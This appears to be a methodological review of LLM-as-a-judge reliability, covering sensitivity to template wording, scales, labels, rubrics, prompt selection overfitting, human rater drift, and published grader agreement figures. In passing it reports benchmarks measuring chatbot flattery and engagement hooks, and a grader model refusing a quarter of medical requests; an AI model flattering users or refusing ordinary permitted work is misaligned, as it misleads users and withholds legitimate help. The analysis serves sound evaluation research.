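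These templates belong to the models being tested. The grader's own instruction stayed the same apart from small adjustments for each benchmark, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of rewording it. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point and add that if LLM graders remove the sensitivity of benchmarks, it becomes more important to know how sensitive the graders themselves are. The grading task was also easy, because Hua and colleagues gave their graders the correct answer and asked only whether the response matched it.

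The objection still partly applies to studies of graders. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their strict reading of the output protects them from it, but strict reading is what Hua and colleagues criticise. JudgeSense counts an answer that the software can't read as a disagreement. This hardly affects the coherence results, because almost all the answers were readable. But on the relevance task, which used medical passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a quarter of the requests. Of its remaining answers, 33% were unreadable under one set of instructions and 12% under the other, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't treat its loss of 0.158 as evidence about wording.

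The safety study had the same problem with Gemini 3 Flash. The model's excess of 7.6 points covers only the answers the software could read, and counting the unreadable ones as changed verdicts would raise it to 26.6 points. A team that rewords its template should therefore check whether the number of unreadable answers changed before looking at the verdicts.

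## Experiments that change the scale, the rubric or what the grader sees

Rewording an instruction should not change a grader's verdicts, but developers also make edits that change what they ask of the grader, such as moving to a longer scale, defining each score in the rubric, translating the instructions or showing the grader more material. These edits may be meant to change verdicts, so counting the changed verdicts is a poor way to judge whether an edit was good. Agreement with human raters is more informative, but a rise in agreement can also be misleading, because the new template may suit the labelled sample by chance, or the grader may now be doing a different task that happens to be closer to what the raters did.

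### The numeric scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. Both could give fractional scores, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely raters could score. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC between the students' and the models' average scores.

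| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

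Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement and the 0–10 scale the worst. The pooled figures and most benchmarks support this, but on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale gave the best agreement. With only 25 items per benchmark, an ICC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the figures for individual benchmarks are too imprecise to show which scale suits which task. The 0–5 scale was best or tied for best for four of the six graders. Mistral 7B did clearly better with 0–100 than with 0–5 (0.643 against 0.596), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well with either.

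The researchers also reran two graders at four temperatures and describe the order of the scales as relatively stable. However, Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at temperature 0.7 and 0.784 at temperature 1. This 0.08 difference is larger than the pooled gap of 0.048 between the best and worst scales. A team choosing a scale for one grader would need several runs to detect a gap of that size.

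The student raters also contributed to the effect. When they used the 0–10 scale, agreement among the six men fell from an ICC of 0.904 to 0.836, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. The men's agreement with the LLMs fell by 0.088 and the women's by 0.026. So the 0–10 scale may look weak largely because a few raters used it inconsistently. This experiment changed the scale for both the humans and the LLMs, whereas a developer might change only the grader's scale and convert the old human labels.

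The pooled ICC of 0.853 is also a poor guide to any single task, since three of the six benchmarks have ICCs below 0.6. On MT-Bench, the models' average score was off by 8.5% of the 0–5 scale, compared with 10.2% on sentence similarity. MT-Bench still had a much lower ICC, as one would expect if the chatbot answers were close in quality.

A team can't assume that an answer an LLM grader scored 4 out of 5 would have received 8 out of 10. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a range of 0 to 1 and compared them across the full benchmarks. The average ICC was 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B reached only 0.48. Some of this inconsistency is random variation between runs, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

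### Labels and their order

The labels on the options can also affect which one a model picks. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Eight models choosing between "Response A" and "Response B" picked B about 61% of the time overall. Small changes to the wording or labels, such as replacing "Response A/B" with "(A)/(B)", could move this share by 5 to 10 points or more. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points but often didn't remove it.

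Telling the models to "avoid any position biases" could make their bias worse. With the "(A)/(B)" labels, this instruction increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 points. Its effect differed with other labels, and in one set-up that had been more balanced without it, option A received only 26.6% of the choices. A developer therefore can't test the labels and the instruction separately and add up the results.

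These tests had no human labels, so they measure bias and instability rather than agreement, but such a bias does limit agreement. Suppose the human raters prefer the first and second answers equally often and the grader picks the second 61% of the time. At least 11% of its verdicts must then differ from theirs, so raw agreement can't exceed 89%. Showing each pair in both orders and combining the results removes most of the bias, while relabeling the answers only shifts it.

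In one test, scores differed greatly depending on whether the scale used numbers or letters. Padolsey had models rate the same item for sexism, and the average was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 but 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant highly sexist. This is possibly because A is usually the best grade, so a model may give an A to an inoffensive text. Padolsey suspects a similar problem with numbers, because models learn from star ratings that higher is better and may then understate how toxic a text is. A rubric for a bad trait needs checking on a few obvious cases before anyone measures agreement.

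The order of criteria had a smaller effect. Models scored clarity about 3.5% lower when it came last in the list than when it came earlier. For ambiguous items in classification tasks, some models changed their answer every time the template or the order of the categories changed. Like small shifts in severity, changes to labels and order seem to affect borderline items most.

### More detail in the rubric

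*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explaining the criterion more fully brings an LLM grader closer to human raters. The researchers used eight datasets with human scores for 34 criteria. In one prompt they asked only for the quality of the response, in a second they named the criterion (for example "Logicality"), and in a third they also defined the criterion and each score from 1 to 5.

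Naming the criterion raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human scores from 0.414 to 0.468, but adding the full rubric only raised it to 0.469. The rubric helped two small models more, raising Llama 3 8B from 0.294 to 0.352 and Mistral from 0.259 to 0.311, but Phi-3 fell from 0.367 to 0.334. A grader asked about general quality can't be expected to match people who rated how surprising a story was, and naming the criterion removed that mismatch. Once the prompt named the criterion, further explanation apparently made little difference for a large model.

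The detailed rubrics helped more with unusual criteria. On one set of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340, whereas on ordinary news summaries it rose only from 0.369 to 0.376. The study may understate the effect of a full rubric, because definitions of each score mainly affect how strict a grader is, and the study's measure, Pearson correlation, isn't affected by how strict a grader is overall.

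In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale. This measure does include severity. They tested five models as graders of student essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The simplest template, "single rubric", contained the experts' own rubric. In a second template, "metaprompting", an LLM rewrote the rubric with an expert persona, detailed decision rules and examples.

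| Grader | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.137 | 0.133 → 0.437 | 0.263 → 0.258 | 0.060 → 0.052 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.131 | 0.098 → 0.436 | 0.120 → 0.129 | 0.038 → 0.133 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.128 | 0.114 → 0.436 | 0.152 → 0.192 | 0.041 → 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.125 | 0.105 → 0.524 | 0.131 → 0.149 | 0.045 → 0.141 |
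| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.152 | 0.146 → 0.437 | 0.175 → 0.184 | 0.105 → 0.214 |

Each cell shows the error with the simple template and then with the rewritten one. The error was larger with the rewritten template in 16 of the 20 comparisons and smaller in only three. But on the essays, the difference was negligible for four of the five graders. Their error of about 0.13 is two thirds of a point on the six-point scale.

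The essay result is surprising because the rewritten rubric contradicts itself. One rule gives the lowest score to any essay at the lowest level on even one dimension, while another gives a 2 to some essays at that level on two dimensions. Graders that followed these rules closely would probably grade less well. Perhaps they relied mostly on a general sense of essay quality, which would also explain why GPT-4 Turbo gained so little from a full rubric.

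I would be wary of reading the results for harmful requests as evidence against detail in general.

Four of the five graders had almost the same error with the rewritten rubric (0.436 or 0.437), which different models are unlikely to reach independently. The most likely explanation is that they gave nearly every response the same score, so the rewriting probably broke something specific in that template.

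Dev and colleagues recommend the simple template and report that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, those figures compare stronger grader models with weaker ones using the same rubric, so they measure the effect of the model. The template's effect is the difference within each row of the table. Splitting the rubric into sub-criteria with separate scores increased the error on essays for all five models, although *Autorubric* (2026), a grading framework, favours separate scores because they show which criteria are unreliable. The RAND study left out reasoning models, so its ranking of templates may not hold for current graders.

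### Prompting strategies in different models and languages

A template that helps one model can harm another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) crossed nine prompting strategies with four open models and 27 languages, producing over a million scores. The choice of model explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of strategy explained 1.2%. The interaction between the two explained another 5.6%, so a strategy's average effect poorly predicts its effect on a given grader.

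These percentages describe the graders' scores, not their agreement with human raters. Most of the scored texts were human-written references without quality ratings. To measure agreement with human raters in languages other than English, the study used about 12,500 machine translations in eleven African languages. The table shows the rank correlation between each grader's scores and the human scores.

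| Template | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions, with a note about the language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Instructions in the language of the text | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Role of a professional translator | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| Translate into English, then score | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Translating the English instructions lowered Aya's correlation by 0.107 and raised Gemma's by 0.049. With so many translations, sampling error is only about 0.01, so it doesn't explain these opposite effects. Other changes had consistent effects across models. For all four graders, the translator role did better than the English instructions, and translating first did worse.

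Compared with a basic English template, translated instructions also raised the average score Gemma gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32. Much of Gemma's increase probably reflects a problem with the basic template. Gemma's average score for reference answers to questions was only 2.29 out of 5 with that template, while its scores with other strategies were similar to the other graders'.

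Poor translations of the instructions could explain some of Aya's losses, since native speakers checked them in only some of the languages. Aya's score fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba, for example. But it also fell by 1.19 in Persian, where the template had been checked, and Gemma's score rose in both languages. The content of the instructions also changed. The printed Catalan template calls the grader an expert and asks for a single score, while the basic English one calls it an evaluator and asks for a score on each criterion first.

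### Showing the grader what the raters saw

Human raters often see material that the grader doesn't. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read the Court's opinion together with the dissent for each of 110 US Supreme Court cases, then answered 14 questions about each text. One question was whether the opinion favours the literal text of a law or its purpose. The possible answers were the two opposing views and "Unknown/Hard to Say".

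Ten LLMs answered the same questions, once with both opinions in the prompt and once with each opinion on its own. All ten agreed more with the annotators when they read the opinions together, as the annotators had. This is the most consistent result among the experiments in this section. A plausible cause is that a dissent usually attacks the majority's reasoning, so reading both makes each one's position easier to see.

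However, the two templates also differ in their instructions. Only the one for separate opinions includes the sentence "Select C if the opinion provides insufficient evidence", where C is "Unknown/Hard to Say". Even with paired opinions, seven of the ten models disagreed with the annotator most often by choosing C when the annotator chose a side. The added instruction could well increase such disagreements. Running the separate template without that sentence would show how much of the gain comes from the second opinion.

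Agreement was higher here because the models did a task closer to the annotators' task, which doesn't mean that they became better at reading a single opinion. If a team will have only one opinion to show the grader, the paired figure doesn't apply, and the team needs labels from people who also read one opinion at a time.

### Choosing the best of many templates

Zheng and colleagues made the paired template their default because it agreed better with the annotators, and they measured its agreement on the same cases they used to choose it. With only two templates and 9,240 labels, chance can't have inflated the measured agreement much. The risk of inflation is greater when a developer tries dozens of templates on a small sample and reports the agreement of the best one.

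Suppose $k$ pass-or-fail templates are equally good, and any two of them give different verdicts on a share $d$ of the items. On $n$ labelled items, the difference between two agreement figures then has a variance of about $d/n$, half of it from each template. The best of the $k$ figures exceeds the true agreement by roughly

$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

on average, where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If the templates differ on 12% of items, the best one looks better than it is by this many percentage points:

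| Templates tried | 50 labels | 200 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

A developer who tries ten templates on the same 200 labels would typically see agreement rise from 85% to almost 88% without any improvement in the grader. When the templates do differ in quality, it still makes sense to pick the one that scores highest, but part of its lead is usually luck. Measuring agreement again on a fresh sample removes that luck, because the developer chose the template before seeing the new labels.

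Automated prompt optimisation makes the problem worse because software can try far more templates than a person can. *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* describes a general move towards using such methods to refine grading guidelines. Dev and colleagues tested one of them, DSPy, which searched for instructions that reduced the error on synthetic examples. On real essays, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 0.319 with the optimised template and 0.128 with the simple one. The researchers suspect that the optimised template was overfitted to the synthetic examples.

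Their method of splitting the rubric shows a milder version of the same problem. Software tuned the weights of the sub-criteria on 85 synthetic essays, and GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on those essays but 0.142 on the real ones. Selection may explain the increase, but so may the way the synthetic essays were made. One LLM wrote each essay to deserve a particular score, and the essay stayed in the sample only if a second LLM gave it that score. This probably removed many borderline essays, which are the hardest to grade. So the fresh sample also has to consist of answers like those the grader will mark in use, with labels from people.

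The fresh sample is no longer fresh once someone uses its results to edit the template again. The test on that sample also needs to include the current template, since the question is usually whether to replace it. With 300 marked answers, the team behind the science grader could compare its candidate templates on 100 and keep the other 200 for a single comparison between the best one and the current template. That comparison would detect a large loss of agreement, but 200 answers would be too few to confirm a gain of 2 points.

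## Studies of how steady the human raters are

Comparing the LLM grader with new marks from the teachers helps show whether the template suited the old sample by chance, provided the teachers still mark as they did before. If they have received different instructions, become stricter or changed their idea of a good answer, agreement can fall even if the template is not at fault.

### The same changes of instruction for people and models

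Survey researchers have known for decades that two questions with the same meaning can draw different answers, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested whether changes to labelling instructions have a similar effect. For each of two tasks, rating a text's offensiveness and naming its emotion, they wrote a base instruction and nine altered versions. Ten crowd workers labelled each text under each version, and no worker saw more than one version of a task. Five open models labelled the same texts 100 times per version.

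For some of the changes, the table shows how far the distribution of labels moved from the distribution under the base instruction. A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical.

| Change | Task | People | Models (average) | Significant for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conjunction changed | Offensiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | No |
| Order of labels reversed | Offensiveness | 0.32 | 0.27 | Yes |
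| Definitions added | Offensiveness | 0.33 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Different number of labels | Offensiveness | 0.35 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Order of labels shuffled | Emotion | 0.29 | 0.21 | No |
| Request to be careful | Emotion | 0.34 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Typing errors in the labels | Emotion | 0.34 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Labels replaced by synonyms | Emotion | 0.44 | 0.42 | Yes |

Nearly all of the human figure is noise because each text had only ten human labels, and this makes people appear more sensitive than the models in most rows. On a five-label task, two groups of ten people from the same population would differ by about 0.3 by chance (assuming the scores are square roots of the divergence, which fits the reported test results). With that noise roughly removed, reversing the order of the labels shifted people's answers by about 0.1 and changing the number of labels shifted them by almost 0.2, both well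 below the figures for the models. Replacing the emotion labels with synonyms shifted people's answers by about 0.3, closer to the models' 0.42.

Some of the significant results may be false positives. The study ran 18 tests, which treated all labels as independent even though each worker labelled 20 texts. If a few harsh workers got the same version, the instruction would seem to have made people harsher. The study had no second group with the base instruction, which would have shown how large such differences are. The two clearest effects came from changing the number of labels and using synonyms, which are also the changes most likely to alter the question.

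A grader's sensitivity to prompt changes is excusable only when human ratings shift in the same direction. Reversing the order of the labels moved Mixtral, one of the five models, further from the human labels (from 0.58 to 0.64), even when the people also saw the reversed order. Sensitivity to plain rewording is harder to excuse, because people were far steadier across wordings than the graders in the paraphrase experiment by Subasic and colleagues.

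### When more than one label is defensible

The comment "Nice work, genius" is harmless if sincere and unkind if sarcastic, so a rater without the context may find both labels reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks force the rater to pick one label, so the human labels used as the reference also reflect how raters happen to settle doubtful cases.

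Suppose people and two LLM graders label 100 comments, 30 of which can be read either way. Both graders label the other 70 correctly.

| | People | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the 30 comments when forced to pick | harmless | toxic | harmless |
| All labels they find defensible for the 30 | both | both | harmless only |
| Agreement with people, forced choice | | 70% | 100% |
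| Agreement with people, all defensible labels | | 100% | 70% |

A team that wants to block every comment that could reasonably be read as toxic needs grader A, because grader B misses the toxic reading in all 30 doubtful comments. The team would choose B if it compared the graders by their agreement on forced choices.

Forced choices alone don't show how many raters would accept each label. If 35% of raters call a comment toxic, the others may have rejected that label, or they may have accepted both labels and picked "harmless". Let $\beta$ be the share of the "harmless" raters who would also accept "toxic". The share of all raters who accept "toxic" is then $0.35 + 0.65\beta$, which is 35% if $\beta$ is 0 and 54.5% if $\beta$ is 0.3. A rule that blocks comments when at least half of the raters accept "toxic" would allow the comment in the first case and block it in the second. Guerdan and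 colleagues prove that forced choices determine which labels raters accept only if every combination of labels has its own option, such as a "maybe" that raters must use whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

In their experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, selecting a grader by forced-choice agreement led to results up to 31% worse than selecting by all defensible labels. However, the datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human side by assuming values of $\beta$ from the range they had measured in the models. For the fluency of summaries, that range was 0.1 to 0.53. When $\beta$ was below about 0.2, comparing the full distribution of forced choices did almost as well as their own method. The 31% is therefore the largest loss in these experiments, and the usual loss depends on the human $\beta$, which the study didn't measure.

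A template edit can create the same mismatch. If the teachers passed answers they were unsure about and a developer adds "when in doubt, fail the answer" to the template, agreement will drop even if the grader and the teachers identify the same strengths and faults in every answer.

### Severity and drift

Researchers in educational testing treat human markers as measuring instruments with errors of their own. Some raters are more severe than others, and some avoid both ends of the scale, a habit known as centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a standard model of these habits, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI output:

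$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}.$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ the score $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$. It depends on the output's quality $\theta_n$, the criterion's difficulty $\delta_i$, the rater's severity $\rho_j$, and a threshold $\tau_{jk}$ that describes how this rater uses the scale. If one rater is equally likely to score an output "good" or "fair", a rater who is one unit more severe has a 27% chance of choosing "good" over "fair".

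Estimating raters' severity requires them to mark some of the same items. If one teacher marks answers 1 to 150 and another marks the rest, lower marks in the second set could come from a stricter teacher or from weaker answers, and the marks alone are not enough to determine which.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used 6,312 ratings by 15 trained raters of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both the previous leader and the human-written summaries. They conclude that raw scores misrepresent the ranking. However, most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a severe rater should have lowered every source by a similar amount, which makes such a large change surprising. They fitted the model separately for each source because a version that included the source couldn't be estimated. Separate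 fits don't automatically share a zero point, which may explain part of the new ranking. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

Pass-or-fail labels have a similar correction. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends a model by Dawid and Skene that estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity, which also describe a grader. All these corrections assume that the raters measure the same thing. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* drops that assumption for labels of racism and sorts raters into groups, each with its own scale of how racist a text is. If two groups rank the texts differently, adjusting for severity can't make their rankings agree, just as a new pass mark can't undo a change in a grader's weights.

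A rater can also change over time, which the Rasch model above doesn't cover. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, two annotators labelled 80 items twice without being told which ones were repeats. One kept their first label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The second annotator also called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The items came in random order, so this jump affected all groups of papers alike and had little effect on comparisons between them. But if a team checks its old template against one week's marks and its new template against the next week's, a change in the rater could be mistaken for an effect of the template.

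### Standards that change during marking

People may also change their criteria as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this, based on a study of nine experienced developers using EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks from a user's criteria and grades. The developers graded a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

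Two developers began by failing any output that contained anything other than proper nouns. When they saw how common such outputs were, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entries were proper nouns. If a developer makes this switch after grading 40 of 100 outputs, and a fifth of all outputs contain mostly, but not only, proper nouns, then eight of the first 40 labels contradict the final standard. A grader that applies the final standard perfectly would then agree with only 92% of the labels. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those grades did not reflect the participant's own judgment.

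Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting the criteria to the outputs. Their study was small and the sessions were short, but *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) also reports that users of a similar tool adjusted both their criteria and their own judgements. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether such changes are real improvements or reactions to particular outputs. In that study, some themes became less common after participants saw outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. If so, a rubric refined on one model's answers may leave out faults typical of another.

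### Human–human agreement as a ceiling or as context

Many evaluators treat the level of agreement between people as the highest a grader can reach. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), for example, recruited 55 people to label 100 samples of possible hate speech and used their agreement to estimate "upper-bound human consistency".

The opposing view is that the figure for human agreement is only context, because it depends on the raters, the items and the rubric. A better rubric may raise it. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, reviewers with a refined rubric reached an alpha of 0.75, while an earlier study with the original criteria had reported 0.32. The two datasets differ, so the rubric may not account for the whole gap, but a grader at 0.5 would be well above the human figure from the earlier study and well below the one from *DETECT*.

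A language model can also agree with a human rater more often than two humans agree with each other and still be a worse grader. This happened in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), where the task was to label where a correction begins. Over 50 judgements, the model used only three of the five labels, while one human used four and the other used all five. The researchers replaced the model with a second person.

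A grader can agree with a rater more often than the rater agrees with their own earlier labels. If a rater gives each item its usual pass-or-fail label with probability $q$, two rounds of marking match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A rater who repeats 84% of labels has a $q$ of about 0.91, so a grader that always gave the usual label would agree with that rater 91% of the time. Rater consistency therefore seems better treated as context for a grader's score than as a ceiling on it, although unsteady raters limit how much any single set of labels can show.

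### Which old labels remain valid after an edit

Old human labels remain valid after an edit to the template if the same raters, given the new rubric, would label the answers the same way. They would if the edit changes only the rubric's phrasing, but usually not if it changes the meaning.

| Edit to the template | Do the old labels still apply? |
|---|---|
| Same instruction in other words | Yes |
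| New answer format for the same verdicts | Yes |
| A rule for doubtful cases | Only to answers that aren't doubtful |
| A new or redefined criterion | Only to answers it doesn't affect |
| A different number of score levels | Only approximately, after conversion |

The experiment by Li, Papay and Klinger shows that a model can appear to agree less with human raters when only one of them gets the new question. With the new number of offensiveness labels, Llama 3.1 8B was at a distance of 0.58 from people who had the old labels but 0.51 from people who also had the new ones. The distance had been 0.52 when both used the old labels, so the apparent loss of agreement came from the mismatch. Three of the other four models were also closer to people with matching labels.

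The frozen human labels in Li's anchor set have the same limit. They work well for detecting a new model version, but if the team behind the science grader now wants to pass only complete answers, a grader that correctly follows the new rule will agree less with the teachers' old marks. The fall in agreement from 0.86 to 0.84 between templates A and B would then not show which template grades better.

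A team can check whether an edit changes the meaning by using a method from *Brittlebench* (2026), in which three experts judged whether a reworded question could still be reliably answered with the same reference answer. The teachers could compare the old and new rubrics the same way on a few dozen answers, including borderline ones.

If the teachers find a change, they need to mark a sample again, and some of those marks would have changed even under the old rubric. In *Autorubric*, a second annotation pass with the same criteria reached an average kappa of only 0.69 with the reference labels, and 0.51 on whether the length was right. Suppose the teachers change 22 of 100 marks under the new rubric and 16 of another 100 when they repeat the old one. The new rubric then accounts for about 6 changes in 100, with a margin of error of plus or minus 11. Marking the same answers under both rubrics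 in one sitting would remove much of this noise, although teachers who see both versions may look for differences.

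## Agreement figures reported from graders in use

Developers who publish results from an LLM grader usually check it against human raters once, with one template, and report how close its agreement with them came to the agreement between humans. Most of these figures look reassuring, but they are often weaker evidence than they first appear. Their strength depends on the number of labels, who gave them and which statistic was used.

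Two typical checks come from studies of chatbot behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour that could make users emotionally dependent, such as flattery or claiming to have feelings. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses against nine rules. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how 14 models respond when a user disputes their answer. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 32,340 responses on four questions, including whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim.

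OpenAI has checked the graders of two larger benchmarks, HealthBench and GDPval. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to grade medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the labels used in that check, and *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, reports how well the physicians agree with each other. GDPval compares models with professionals on work tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a grader that chooses the better of two pieces of work.

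| Grader | Human labels | Statistic | Grader and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUDAIMONIA | 90 responses, two annotators each | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| EUDAIMONIA, new sample | 180 responses, two annotators each | Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| User disagreement (what happened to the claim) | 320 responses from one expert, 100 of them also from a second | Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.54 |
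| HealthBench | 29,511 cases, two to five physicians each | Macro F1 | 0.709 | 0.672 |
| GDPval | Expert comparisons on 208 tasks | Agreement, with half credit for some ties | 65.7% | 70.8% |

### EUDAIMONIA

Huang and colleagues conclude from the 90 responses that their grader agrees with people about as consistently as people agree with each other. The sample is too small to show this with much confidence. The human–human kappa of 0.76 has a margin of error of about 0.14, and the grader's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86.

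Unusually, they then collected labels for 180 new responses, 20 for each rule. Kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.65, which could be due to chance or the different mix of rules. The grader agreed with the annotators 97.5% of the time on fabricated personal information but only 70% of the time on flattery, although the annotators agreed with each other on 90% of the flattery responses. Twenty responses per rule is very few, but two other models that graded the same responses did even worse on flattery (65% each), so the weakness is probably real. The pooled kappa is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust the flattery results.

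Huang and colleagues also fitted the template to one model, revising the rubrics until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. With the same prompts, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.60 on the 90 responses and 0.44 on the 180. It did worst on the rule against "engagement hooks" (tactics that prolong a conversation), where it agreed with the annotators 57.5% of the time and they agreed with each other 95% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 found a violation of this rule in 79% of the responses checked for it, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49%.

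Using GPT-5.4 as the grader hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it raises every model's violation rate by 2 to 13 points. Claude Opus 5.5 goes from 28.5% to 41.2% and GPT-5.5 from 27.6% to 34.7%, so the gap between them grows from 0.9 to 6.5 points. Favouritism may explain some of that growth. Huang and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 is up to about 4 points more lenient towards Claude Opus models than GPT-5.4 is, after allowing for the general difference in strictness.

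When software couldn't read the grader's verdict on a response from one of the four newest models, Huang and colleagues graded the response again with a second template, which they had written for longer conversations. This happened in 674 of 12,588 checks, or about 5%. They give no separate agreement figure for the second template. It could have changed the four models' average violation rate by at most about 5 percentage points, but the actual effect is unknown.

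### The study of user disagreement

The kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 in the study by Alnasser and colleagues come from different sets of responses. The grader's kappa measures its agreement with one expert on 320 responses. The human–human kappa is based on only 100 of those responses and has a margin of error of about 0.14.

On those 100 responses, the two experts gave the same label for what happened to the claim 69 times, and the grader matched only 31 of those 69 labels (44.9%). This is odd because graders normally do better where people agree, and this one matched the experts' shared labels in 84% to 96% of cases on the other questions. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the grader's 71% agreement on all 320 responses. Even if the grader matched the first expert on every response where the two experts disagreed, its agreement with that expert would be 62% on the 100 and 75% on the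 other 220. If it matched the first expert on about half of those disputed responses, the two rates would differ by about 35 points. Either the 100 responses were unusually hard for the grader or one of the published figures is wrong.

Most of the disagreement is over how far a model revised its claim. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa rose to 0.67, both between the grader and the experts and between the experts themselves, and the grader matched 85% of the labels the experts agreed on. So their finding that models keep at least part of the claim in 83% of responses is better supported than their headline finding that models fully maintain it in 65%.

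They also tried GPT-5.4-mini as the grader. Its kappa averaged 0.67 over the four questions, the same as Llama's, but it was 0.40 on the question about the claim. A team that looked only at the average would have thought the two graders were interchangeable.

### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench's check has no shortage of labels, with 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians. Each one records whether a response meets a criterion. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark that uses the same statistic, defines macro F1 as the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, met and not met:

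$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \tfrac12\left(F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}\right).$$

For each class $c$, $TP_c$ is the number of cases that both the grader and the physician put in $c$, $FP_c$ is the number that only the grader put in $c$, and $FN_c$ is the number that only the physician put in $c$.

The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. If the grader marks the same share as met, its macro F1 of 0.709 corresponds roughly to a raw agreement of 79% and a kappa of 0.42, and it would correctly identify only 55% of the criteria that physicians consider unmet. A grader that marked every criterion as met would have a raw agreement of 77% but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

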